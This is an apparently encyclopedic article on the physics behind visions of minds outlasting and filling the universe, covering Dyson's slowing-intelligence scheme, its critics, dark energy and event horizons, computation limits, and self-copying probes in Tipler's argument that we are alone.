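# Cosmological visions of machine intelligence filling the universe

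## The physics and the assumptions behind these visions

Between 1979 and the early 2000s a small number of physicists, roboticists and futurists wrote about the very distant future of intelligence. They described minds that leave Earth, travel between the stars at close to the speed of light and rebuild the matter they find there into computers. Several of them expected machine succession, the replacement of humans by machine minds as the leading form of intelligence. The main texts are these:

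- 1979: Freeman Dyson, *Time Without End*. Life in an ever-expanding universe could think for ever on a finite store of energy.
- 1980: Frank Tipler, *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*. Any advanced civilisation would by now have filled the galaxy with spacecraft that copy themselves.
- 1986: John Barrow and Frank Tipler, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. Life spreads through the whole universe and reaches a final state, the Omega Point.
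- 1988: Hans Moravec, *Mind Children*. Robots succeed humans as their offspring, and human minds move into computers.
- 1992: Hans Moravec, *Pigs in Cyberspace*. A growing region of space turns all its matter into computation.
- 1994: Frank Tipler, *The Physics of Immortality*. A collapsing universe supplies infinite computation, enough to bring back the dead.
- Late 1990s: Robert Bradbury, *Matrioshka Brains*. Nested shells of computers surround a star and use all its light.
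- 1999: Hans Moravec, *Robot*. Companies and former humans leave Earth and redesign themselves without limits.
- 1999: Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Intelligence grows until it decides the fate of the universe.
- 2003: Nick Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste*. Each second of delay in settling space costs an enormous number of possible lives.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* followed in 2005 and belong to the same family.

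### Open and closed universes

When Dyson wrote, cosmologists worked with two simple models of the future. Both begin with the Big Bang, and in both the gravity of matter slows the expansion down. With enough matter, the expansion stops and turns into a collapse. This is the closed universe, finite in volume and in lifetime. With less matter the expansion goes on for ever, always slowing, and this is the open universe. Dyson describes the closed case with two equations,

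t = T₀(ψ − sin ψ),  R = cT₀(1 − cos ψ),

where t is time, R is the radius of the universe, c is the speed of light, T₀ is a constant that observation could in principle fix, and ψ runs from 0 to 2π. The radius grows until ψ = π and then shrinks back to zero at t = 2πT₀. Dyson took T₀ to be at least 10¹⁰ years, so the whole history lasts something like 10¹¹ years. For the open universe, hyperbolic functions replace the sine and cosine,

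t = T₀(sinh ψ − ψ),  R = cT₀(cosh ψ − 1),

and R grows without limit. Dyson summed up the prevailing view of these two futures as a choice between being fried and being frozen.

The average density of matter determined which one we live in. The critical density, which separates the two, is a few hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. A universe at exactly this density keeps slowing but never stops expanding, so it shares the fate of an open universe. The philosopher Rüdiger Vaas recalls in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* (2006) that astronomers had been looking since at least 1970 for two numbers that would settle the question: the Hubble constant, which is the present rate of expansion, and the deceleration parameter, which describes how quickly the expansion slows. A deceleration parameter above 0.5 meant that the universe would eventually collapse.

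In the early 1990s, nobody knew the universe's expansion rate or density accurately enough to tell whether it would expand forever or collapse. Published values of the Hubble constant, which measures the expansion rate, differed by nearly a factor of two. Counting stars and gas gave a density far below the critical value that separates the two fates, but most matter is dark and detectable only through its gravity, and nobody knew how much of it to add. Measuring the deceleration directly requires light sources of known brightness billions of light-years away, and galaxies are poor ones because they change as they age. Inflation, the leading theory of the early universe, predicted a density almost exactly at the critical value, so it didn't help tell the two fates apart.

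Dyson admitted to a "philosophical bias" for the open universe and said that the closed one gave him claustrophobia. Ten years earlier, the astronomer Martin Rees had published a study of the collapse of a closed universe. In Prospect's *The science of eternity* (2002), he recalls that many cosmologists at the time suspected the collapse would happen. Dyson expected observation to settle the question before long, but it took nineteen years, and the result fitted neither the open nor the closed model.

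### Accelerating expansion and the event horizon

The evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up came from Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all reach nearly the same peak brightness once astronomers correct for the colour of the light and how slowly it fades. A supernova's apparent brightness therefore gives its distance, and its redshift, the stretching of its light, shows how much space has expanded since the explosion. In early 1998 two teams announced that distant supernovae were too faint, and so too far away, for an expansion that had been slowing down. Adam Riess and colleagues found distances 10 to 15 per cent greater than expected in a universe with little matter and no other ingredient. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that a 1997 plan for a workshop on "missing energy" at first drew a few dozen people, and that television cameras turned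 up after the announcement.

Physicists call the cause of the accelerating expansion of space dark energy, and it makes up about 70 per cent of the energy in the universe. They describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Anything with w below −1/3 pushes space apart. The simplest candidate is the cosmological constant, with w = −1. Its density stays the same as space expands, while matter thins out, so it must eventually dominate. On Vaas's account, dark energy began to dominate about five billion years ago. With dark energy, the amount of matter alone no longer determines the fate of the universe, since a large enough cosmological constant keeps even a closed universe expanding for ever.

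For anyone who hopes to fill the universe, the important consequence is a boundary. Suppose a light signal leaves Earth today. Space stretches ahead of it while it travels. The furthest it can ever get, measured on a map of where the galaxies are now, is

D = c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from today to the infinite future,

where a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today. In the open universes of the older texts a(t) grows no faster than t itself in the long run, the integral has no upper limit, and the signal sooner or later arrives everywhere. Under a cosmological constant a(t) ends up growing exponentially, as e^(Ht), and the integral converges to roughly c/H. With present measurements that comes to about 17 billion light-years. No signal that leaves now can cross a greater distance, in either direction, and this limit is the event horizon. A spacecraft does worse than light, so the reachable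 universe, meaning the galaxies that a craft leaving now could still get to, is finite and shrinks with every year of waiting.

Dyson calculated that in his open-universe model the number of visible galaxies grows with the square of time. But if the expansion accelerates, as Rees explains in Prospect, our descendants would lose contact with every galaxy outside the small group around the Milky Way. Acceleration also prevents the slowing expansion that Dyson's scheme relied on and the collapse that Tipler's Omega Point needs.

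### Is dark energy weakening?

The horizon is permanent only if the acceleration is, and since 2024 there have been signs that dark energy changes over time. Many of them come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures the redshifts of 5,000 objects at once from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler. Its apparent size at different epochs shows how space has grown. They then fit the results with

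w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where w₀ is the value today and wₐ describes how it has changed. A cosmological constant means w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. The DESI distances alone agree well with a cosmological constant. The trouble starts when they are set beside the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. For that combination a changing dark energy fits better at 3.1 sigma, and adding supernovae gives anything from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. (If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a three-sigma discrepancy about once in 370 tries. Physicists normally want five sigma before they claim a discovery.)

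The highest of those figures used supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, and fell to 3.2 sigma after a recalibration. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, point out that the recalibration moved the result from supernovae alone by less than 0.2 sigma but the combined result by about one sigma. A signal that depends so heavily on how several datasets combine is sensitive to small errors in any of them. Their own merged catalogue of 2,884 supernovae, together with the other data, gives 3.3 sigma, with w₀ near −0.86 and wₐ near −0.60. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises the model in which dark energy changes for its extra parameters, favours that model only weakly.

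Other analyses give similar results. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found evidence for changing dark energy at 2.2 sigma from the Dark Energy Survey alone and 3.0 after adding DESI and the microwave background. Leaving out the supernovae still gave 2.6, so supernova calibration cannot fully explain the signal. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five different formulas for the change and got between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. However, DESI repeats the same test with each data release, which makes a chance result more likely. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) calculates that a result that needs 1.96 sigma in a single test needs 2.58 after five. Three sigma still exceeds that threshold, but by a smaller margin than it seems.

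If the signal is real, w₀ = −0.86 means that dark energy is now thinning out, but slowly. If w stayed at that value, a doubling in the size of the universe would reduce the density of dark energy by a quarter and that of matter by seven eighths. Because w₀ is far below −1/3, the expansion is still accelerating. The formula is a fit to the past, so what happens later depends on the model. In the oscillating model of *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026), w climbs towards positive values in the future. If the acceleration ended for good and expansion continued, the integral above would again have no limit and the event horizon would disappear. A collapse would be more drastic, but Schilling (2026) describes it as a remote possibility in *Dark energy could be fading*.

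Specialists differ on how seriously to take this. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Ofer Lahav of the Dark Energy Survey said in January 2026, in STFC's *Scientists release most detailed analysis on expanding Universe*, that the survey's headline results support a constant dark energy. The full five-year DESI analysis, with some 47 million objects mapped, should follow in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. Until then, endless acceleration and the horizon it implies remain the standard expectation, though less well supported than in 2023.

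### Entropy, erasure and storage

Any mind needs usable energy to run. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from outside. It is given by S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Melting a gram of ice raises its entropy by about 1.2 joules per kelvin, which means it takes about 10²³ more bits to specify the exact microscopic state of the water.

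Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system cannot decrease. Engines, cells and computers all run on differences, such as the temperature difference between a hot star and a cold sky, and they even out these differences by using them. Heat death is the end of that process, when everything is at the same temperature and the remaining energy can no longer do any work. Dyson estimated that in an open universe, the last low-mass stars will have cooled after about 10¹⁴ years.

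The expansion of the universe makes waste heat somewhat easier to shed, because it keeps cooling the sky that must absorb the heat, which is now at about 3 kelvin. A cosmological constant limits this cooling because it creates an event horizon, which gives off faint radiation much as a black hole does. Vaas puts the final temperature at about 10⁻²⁹ kelvin. Life that had cooled to that temperature could no longer get rid of heat.

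The Landauer limit ties these temperatures to computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the cell falls by k ln 2. The surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature T they gain it as heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2.

Erasing a bit at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules or so. This minimum energy is proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvin a joule can erase a hundred times as many bits. That is why people who plan for very large minds are drawn to cold places and to long waits for the universe to cool.

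The limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle compute in reversible steps, with as little waste heat as one likes if it runs slowly enough. But once a finite memory is full, it can store something new only by erasing something old. Vaas gives this as one reason to doubt that a finite supply of energy could support infinitely many thoughts.

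Memory has a ceiling too. Jacob Bekenstein found it in 1981 by thinking about black holes. If a small object could hold unlimited entropy, someone could lower it into a black hole and the total entropy of the world would go down. To prevent this, the information I in a region of radius R and total energy E must obey

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E includes the energy of mass, mc². For 1.5 kilograms of matter in a ball of 7 centimetres' radius, about the size of a brain, the Bekenstein bound is some 3 × 10⁴² bits. Real brains come nowhere near it, since the bound covers every arrangement that physics could allow in that space.

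Because the bound is finite, a mind confined to a fixed region with a fixed energy has a finite number of possible states, and it must start to repeat them if it lives long enough. It has to grow to keep having new thoughts forever. An event horizon limits that growth, and Rees concluded in Prospect that cosmic acceleration sets "a permanent limit on how large and complex anything can get".

### Known physics, and mind as a pattern

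Calculations that run to 10¹⁴ years and beyond assume that the laws of physics stay the same and that we already know the relevant ones. Dyson stated both assumptions openly. His evidence for the first came from Oklo in Gabon, where a natural nuclear reactor ran about two billion years ago. The isotopes it left behind show that the strengths of nuclear and electric forces cannot have drifted by more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ per year. He said he could offer no experimental evidence for the second. For simplicity, he assumed that protons are perfectly stable. If protons do decay, all ordinary matter will eventually disintegrate, though no experiment has yet detected such a decay.

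The other assumption all these texts share is that a mind is a pattern, which can run on other material if that material is organised in the right way. Bostrom also gives a lower estimate, for biological humans, that doesn't need this assumption. Uploading, which means moving a human mind into a computer by copying its pattern, depends on it directly, and so does any hope that a planet-sized computer would have experiences.

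Dyson asked whether the basis of consciousness is "matter" or "structure". He imagined a copy of his brain with the same structure but made of different materials. If the answer is "matter", life can exist only in flesh and blood. It needs warmth, liquid water and a steady supply of energy, and it ends when these run out. If it is "structure", life can take whatever form suits the conditions. His examples were a sentient computer and an intelligent cloud of dust grains, the second borrowed from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle.

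Dyson assumed "structure" as a "working hypothesis" without arguing for it, explaining that he was a philosophical optimist. He also thought that experimental biology might answer the question fairly soon, but it has not. The physics in this section doesn't answer it either, because the Landauer limit gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit whether or not anyone experiences the computation.

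## Dyson's intelligence that slows down for ever

*Time Without End* began as four lectures that Freeman Dyson gave at New York University in the autumn of 1978. The physicist Steven Weinberg had recently published a popular book on the Big Bang, with 150 pages on the first three minutes and five on the whole of the future. Weinberg remarked at the end that the better we understand the universe, the more pointless it seems. Dyson disliked both the brief treatment of the future and the remark. He concluded that an open universe never freezes into stillness, that life can survive in it for ever, and that distant societies might be able to stay in contact. If he was right, he thought, there would always be something new to find, and physics would have its own version of Gödel's theorem, which shows that no finite set of axioms exhausts mathematics.

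Dyson devotes his third lecture, on biology, to the argument for survival. He works out how a mind that is pure structure would behave at low temperatures.

### A living thing at any temperature

Dyson started from what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. Physicists describe a system by its Hamiltonian H, a mathematical object that contains the energies the system can have and so fixes how quickly it changes. Imagine copying a living creature, quantum state by quantum state, into some other material, so that the copy has the Hamiltonian

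H_c = λ U H U⁻¹.

Here U translates states of the creature into states of the copy, and λ is a number that multiplies every energy. The temperature of the surroundings also changes from T to λT. According to the hypothesis, the copy is alive and has the same experiences as the original, but does everything more slowly, at λ times the speed.

With λ = 1/100, a person who lives at 300 kelvin is copied as a creature that lives at 3 kelvin, and a thought that took one second takes a hundred. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, makes this plausible, because dividing all the energies by 100 slows every process by the same factor. The creature's signals stay readable because the noise from random thermal motion, which disturbs any message in a nerve or a wire, weakens in step with the temperature. In a June 1998 interview for Web of Stories, *Survival in an older and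 colder universe*, Dyson explained that life depends on the ratio of signal to noise, not on absolute amounts of energy, and concluded that a cold universe suits life better than a hot one.

Dyson's rule compares a series of lizards, each adapted to a different temperature. It does not describe an existing lizard cooling down, whose metabolism would fall exponentially with its temperature. Dyson conceded that no experiment could test the rule, and that he had no idea what would replace muscle, nerve, eye or brain in extreme cold. A considerable practical difficulty is that the mass and charge of the electron fix the energy levels of atoms, so no engineer can reduce those levels by a factor of a million.

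If the hypothesis holds, a clock is the wrong way to measure a life. The right measure is subjective time,

u = f ∫ θ(t) dt,

where θ is the temperature at which the creature lives and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second. With this choice of f, a human being at 300 kelvin gets one unit of u every second, and Dyson called the unit a moment of consciousness. At 3 kelvin a moment lasts a hundred seconds.

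He then defined the complexity Q of a creature as the entropy it produces per moment, counted in bits. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin. Over one second that makes 200/300, or about 0.67 joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 7 × 10²² bits, which Dyson rounded to 10²³. For humanity as a whole he took 10³³, which corresponds to ten billion people. A creature or society of complexity Q then uses energy at the rate

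m = k f Q θ².

One factor of θ arises because getting rid of entropy takes energy in proportion to temperature, as erasing a bit does under the Landauer limit. The other arises because the pace of life also falls in proportion to temperature. A creature that halves its temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

This already seems to allow an intelligence to live for ever. Suppose its temperature falls as t^−a, with a above 1/2 and at most 1. The number of thoughts it has then grows as the integral of t^−a, which has no upper limit, while the total energy it uses grows as the integral of t^−2a, which stays finite.

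### Waste heat and hibernation

The trouble is the heat. A body in empty space can lose heat only by radiating it, and Dyson proved an upper limit on the electromagnetic power that a piece of matter with N electrons can give off. The limit is proportional to Nθ³. The creature produces heat in proportion to Qθ². As it cools, its ability to shed heat therefore shrinks faster than the heat itself, and at some temperature the two are equal. A creature that is always awake cannot go below

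θ_min = (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin.

Dyson estimated that the Earth's biosphere contains 10⁴² electrons, which gives humanity a Q/N of 10⁻⁹ and a temperature floor of 10⁻²¹ kelvin. At that temperature, a single moment lasts about 10¹⁶ years and the whole society uses about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ watts. But even this constant power use would eventually exhaust any finite supply of energy. More electrons or a simpler society would lower the floor without removing it, and Dyson expected Q/N to rise as societies became more sophisticated.

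His way out was hibernation. The society wakes for a fraction g of the time and sleeps for the rest. While awake it is in contact with a radiator at temperature θ. To sleep, it breaks the contact and cools until its metabolism practically stops, and the radiator, still at θ, goes on shedding heat into space. The average heat production falls to kfQgθ², the capacity of the radiator stays the same, and the condition becomes

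θ > (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² × g kelvin.

If g falls in proportion to θ, both sides shrink together, so a society that satisfies the condition once satisfies it for ever.

Suppose, then, that θ and g both fall as t^−p. Thought proceeds at a rate proportional to gθ and energy use at a rate proportional to gθ², which gives

subjective time ∝ ∫ t^−2p dt,  energy used ∝ ∫ t^−3p dt.

The integral of t^−s out to infinity is finite when s is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. Endless subjective time therefore requires 2p ≤ 1, and finite energy use requires 3p > 1, so p must be greater than 1/3 and at most 1/2. Dyson left out p = 1/2, where subjective time still grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of t. The society must also stay warmer than the sky, which absorbs its heat. This is easy in a universe whose expansion keeps slowing, because the sky cools at least as fast as t^−2/3.

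Dyson chose p = 3/8 for his example. Subjective time then grows as the fourth root of the age of the universe, and the power needed falls as t^−9/8. The table shows a society that starts on this schedule today, fully awake at 300 kelvin, with the present age of the universe rounded to 10¹⁰ years.

| Age of the universe (years) | Temperature when awake (kelvin) | Fraction of time awake | Clock time per moment, sleep included | Subjective time (moments) | Energy unspent |
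|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 300 | 1 | 1 second | 10¹⁸ | 100% |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | 10⁻³ | 12 days | 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.0003 | 10⁻⁶ | 32,000 years | 10²² | 1% |
| 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10²² years | 10²⁸ | 0.001% |

A society as complex as present-day humanity would need a total of 6 × 10³⁰ joules to keep going for ever. It would use nine tenths of this before the year 10¹⁸, and the last thousandth of a per cent would support infinitely more thought than all the energy used before it. The total equals a little over four hours of the Sun's output. Dyson said eight, but the error does not affect his argument. He added that a galaxy's energy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

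Dyson ran the same calculation for a closed universe, where life would have to speed up as the sky heats. A creature that stays close to the temperature of the background radiation during the collapse needs infinite energy and still gets only a finite subjective time, and running hotter or cooler doesn't help. Tipler later adopted Dyson's idea of subjective time and looked for a different source of energy in the collapse.

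An endless life also needs memory that can keep growing. A society with a fixed number of atoms can store only a fixed number of bits in digital memory, so Dyson suggested analog memory, which keeps a record in a quantity that varies continuously. His example was the angle between two stars. As the universe expands and the stars recede, the angle can hold more and more significant digits. Its capacity grows with the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow but has no upper limit.

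Dyson left open what kind of being would live like this. He thought it likely that even cold, solid objects of human size would collapse into black holes after 10 to the power 10²⁶ years, while dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across would last for ever. If so, the dust cloud he had imagined as a body for a mind would serve better than the computer he had also imagined. He called these beings our descendants and treated the change of body as a continuation of biological evolution. He did not argue in the lecture that machines should or would replace human beings.

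### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Twenty years later Krauss and Starkman, two physicists at Case Western Reserve University, concluded in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life cannot last for ever in any universe. They accepted the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument and challenged the other requirements of Dyson's plan.

Dyson had assumed a finite store of energy, and Krauss and Starkman tried to show that no civilisation can ever collect more than a finite amount. Suppose it puts all the energy it finds into building machines that look for more. Matter thins out as space expands, so the total stays finite unless each tonne of machinery sweeps up a volume per year that grows at least in proportion to time. Gravity is the only force with a chance of reaching that far, but beyond a certain distance the expansion of space stops it from pulling anything in. A universe at exactly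 the critical density might be an exception, because larger and larger structures can go on forming there, but the largest of them collapse into black holes with their inhabitants inside. Collecting background radiation also fails, unless the collector starts out heavier than the entire visible universe. Vaas reports that John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik dispute the result. They think that even the slightest unevenness in the universe would produce enough tidal energy to run a computer indefinitely.

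Dyson's scheme needs only a finite amount of energy, so a finite energy supply does not threaten it. A finite supply of matter does, and the first problem is the alarm clock that must wake the hibernating society. A working clock is a system of some complexity and gives off heat, so it has a lowest working temperature, as the society does, but it cannot hibernate. Any clock made of a limited number of particles will also eventually break down, if only through a quantum fluctuation, and nobody will be awake to repair it.

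Dyson's formula for the heat a radiator can shed stops working when the wavelength of the radiation becomes much larger than the radiator. At 3 × 10⁻¹³ kelvin, the temperature in the last row of the table, that wavelength is about ten million kilometres, or 25 times the distance to the Moon. The only remedy is to make the body grow along with the universe.

Krauss and Starkman's most general argument doesn't depend on the scaling hypothesis. Reversible computing needs contact with a heat bath, and they argue that contact with the background radiation fades, because an object of fixed size will only ever receive a finite number of its photons. A mind with finite memory must also erase data, and each erasure leaves it in a lower energy state. Infinitely many thoughts would therefore need infinitely many energy levels, but a finite object has a lowest level and only a finite number above it.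 A mind could escape this limit by shuffling the same data for ever, which they refuse to count as life. They do accept that beings with a metabolism like ours could last more than 10⁵⁰ years.

In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, the cosmologists Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues accepted this conclusion without doing a new calculation. They then asked whether a doomed civilisation could at least send a message into a newly forming region of the universe.

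### Analog and digital life

Dyson was delighted to have opponents and argued with them by e-mail for two years. In the summary of a talk, NASA's *Life in the Universe*, he says both sides defined life as a material system that can acquire, store, process and use information to organise its activities. They disagreed about what kind of information that is. Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, concluded that both sides were right, because digital life must end but analog life need not end.

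Digital life stores information in separate states, as a CD does, while analog life stores it in continuous quantities, like the groove of an LP. In a digital machine, a fixed energy gap separates each state from the next. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the machine can't absorb or emit energy. It keeps the information in its lowest states but can't do anything with it. Dyson accepted this argument and agreed that it applies to any system confined to a fixed volume.

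He then returned to the cloud of dust. Each grain has long since cooled to its own lowest state, so the cloud's temperature comes entirely from the random motion of the grains. Electric and gravitational energies vary inversely with distance, so a cloud of size L has a temperature proportional to 1/L and must expand as it cools. A grain's momentum is proportional to the square root of the temperature, or L^−1/2. The number of quantum states open to a grain is proportional to its range of position times its range of momentum in each of the three dimensions, which gives (L × L^−1/2)³ = L^3/2. The number of states therefore grows as the cloud cools, so the cloud never runs out of them.

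This answers the argument about energy levels, provided that such a cloud can exist. Vaas thinks that analog life might escape the broken alarm clock as well. But to be a mind, the cloud would need more than a large number of available states. Something in it would have to set those states, read them and keep them apart from noise, with forces that get weaker as the cloud spreads, and Dyson offered no design for that. He cited a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that a simple analog device can measure quantities no digital computer can calculate, but he admitted that the theorem has no bearing on biology and only makes his conclusion less surprising.

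The distinction also made Dyson wary of uploading. Human genes are digital, but nobody knew how the brain stores memories. If the brain is partly analog, a person copied into a digital computer might lose some of their "finer feelings". Dyson did not want to be uploaded, and said that if he had to choose, he would take the black cloud every time. Here too he was thinking of people who change their own form to survive.

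### Life in an accelerating universe

That quarrel was about a universe whose expansion keeps slowing. In his interview of June 1998, a few months after the supernova teams had announced that the expansion is speeding up, Dyson still thought the observations pointed to an open, slowing universe. With a cosmological constant, his scheme fails for a much simpler reason. No radiator can cool below the 10⁻²⁹ kelvin of the event horizon's radiation, so every moment of consciousness requires some minimum energy, and a finite store of energy can sustain only a finite number of them. Krauss and Starkman add that the radiation is useless as fuel, since chilling a body enough to exploit it takes more energy than it returns.

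The end would still be far off. On the schedule in the table, the society reaches 10⁻²⁹ kelvin after about 10⁹⁴ years and 10³⁹ moments, with enough energy left for roughly twice as many more. The total is finite, but it is 10²¹ times the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

Dyson conceded this point. In the New York Times article *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, Overbye (2002) reported that Dyson agreed with the gloomy view of an accelerating universe, though the wording is Overbye's. Dyson was more guarded in his e-mail to Overbye, writing, "At present all possibilities are open." He thought the observations could be wrong and that our descendants might learn to rearrange galaxies and keep some from disappearing over the horizon.

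Acceleration alone doesn't settle the matter, however. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), repeated the calculation for other kinds of dark energy. If the ratio w stays constant, the expansion rate H obeys

dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H².

For w = −1 the right-hand side is zero, so H stays constant, and so does the temperature of the horizon, which is proportional to H. For any constant w above −1, even −0.99, H and the temperature both fall as 1/t. Dyson's society only has to cool as t^−p with p no greater than 1/2, so the sky stays colder than the society for ever. The hints from DESI that dark energy is weakening therefore matter a great deal, but the fits that favour weakening have w changing with time, in which case whether the sky stays colder depends on how w changes.

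Freese and Kinney worked out one such family, in which dark energy comes from a slowly changing field φ with an energy density proportional to φⁿ. The horizon then cools as t^−|n/(4−n)|. For life to continue forever, |n/(4−n)| has to exceed 1/3, as it does when n is below −2. With n = −1 it is only 1/5, so the horizon cools too slowly and life ends.

They also agreed with Dyson about energy states. The lowest energy available in an accelerating universe depends on the size of the horizon, and if the horizon grows, new lower states keep appearing. They called this argument speculative and were unsure whether such a system still counts as finite. On their account, memory stays finite because acceleration carries any further building material out of reach. Life might go on indefinitely, though no individual could. Quantum computers might enormously reduce the energy needed, but only by a constant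 factor, which cannot make an infinite total finite.

### Waiting for a colder universe

If dark energy is constant after all, Dyson's schedule looks wasteful, because it uses most of the energy while the universe is still warm. A society that slept from the start and used the same 6 × 10³⁰ joules at close to 10⁻²⁹ kelvin would get about 6 × 10⁴⁹ moments, some ten billion times as many as under Dyson's schedule.

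In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković used this idea as a possible explanation for why we see no aliens. Some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hot season. Similarly, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible might gather its resources now and leave them almost untouched until the universe has cooled. By the Landauer limit, waiting would multiply the number of bits it can erase by about 10³⁰, which is roughly today's 3 kelvin divided by the final temperature. We would not see such civilisations because they would be dormant. The hypothesis requires aliens who are much older than we are, care above all about the total amount of computation, don't mind when it happens and can keep control of their resources in the meantime.

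Charles Bennett, the pioneer of reversible computing, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel responded to the aestivation hypothesis in a 2019 comment. They accept the Landauer limit but reject the unstated assumption that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending it into the cosmic background. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy, and any of it can take up the entropy instead. The simplest example is a blank memory, where a computer can clear an unwanted bit by swapping it with a zero. Each bit erased uses up one bit of order. This ratio is the same at 3 kelvin as at 10⁻²⁹ kelvin, so waiting for the universe to cool doesn't improve it.

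A joule used today is lost to the cold future only if its waste heat escapes. Suppose the civilisation keeps the heat in a well-insulated tank at 3 kelvin. Each joule that goes into the tank has already powered about 3 × 10²² erasures. Once the sky has cooled, that joule can flow from the tank into the sky and power almost as many further erasures as if it had never been used, because the earlier ones are only about one part in 10³⁰ of the total. Bennett and his colleagues agree that the background may be the only place left to put entropy in the very distant future, but for now there are plenty of others. Aliens who plan to do most of their thinking in the far future therefore have no thermodynamic reason to sleep until then, and the fact that we see no sign of them needs a different explanation.

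## Self-copying probes and the race to the frontier

Dyson and his critics argued about how long a mind could last. Most people who have worked on the separate problem of how much of the universe it could fill start from the self-copying probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. One successful launch could lead to a visit to every star in the galaxy without the senders supplying anything more.

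### A machine that copies itself

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs in order to reproduce. If a machine builds its offspring from a stored description, the offspring needs that description too, so the description seems to have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. A universal constructor, which can build anything for which it has instructions and materials, reads the description and builds a new machine. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. The description has to cover the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. Biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells, which read their DNA to make proteins and duplicate it when they divide.

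Von Neumann's proof concerned an abstract machine on an endless grid of squares. A self-copying probe would brake as it reached a star, mine an asteroid or comet, and build a factory. The factory would build more probes, complete with rockets and fuel, and launch them at the nearest stars without a probe. The parent would stay behind to explore, report home or build a colony.

If every probe makes two copies, the 37th generation already has more members than the galaxy has stars, taking the usual round figure of 10¹¹. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and probes that travel in short hops need thousands of generations to cross it. The crossing time therefore depends on how fast the front moves and hardly at all on how many copies each probe makes. With hops of length d, a cruising speed v and a copying time t, the front advances at

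w = d / (d/v + t).

Suppose probes travel 10 light-years per hop at a tenth of the speed of light, then spend 500 years making copies at each stop. Each hop takes 100 years, so the front advances 10 light-years every 600 years and crosses the galaxy in 6 million. Because copying takes up most of that time, doubling the probes' speed would only cut the total to 5.5 million years, while halving the copying time would cut it to 3.5 million.

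### Tipler's argument that we are alone

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy, because their ships would have reached us long ago. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, Hart estimated that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years without stopping, or in two million years if they paused to settle. In a 1980 paper, Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-copying probes. The paper also appeared in Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981).

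Tipler assumed that any species able to send radio messages between the stars would also have rockets as good as ours and would soon have computers as intelligent as a person. Computer experts at the time expected such machines within a century. He thought humanity could start exploring the galaxy with existing rockets as soon as it had them. A chemical rocket that swings past Jupiter and then fires close to the Sun can leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres per second, or 0.0003 times the speed of light. A machine could travel to the nearest star at that speed, though the trip would take more than ten thousand years.

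| Assumptions | Hop (light-years) | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Copying time | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 | 0.1 | 500 years | 6 million years |
| Tipler, nuclear rockets | 5 | 0.05 | 100 years | 4 million years |
| Tipler, rockets of 1979 | 5 | 0.0003 | short beside the flight | 300 million years |

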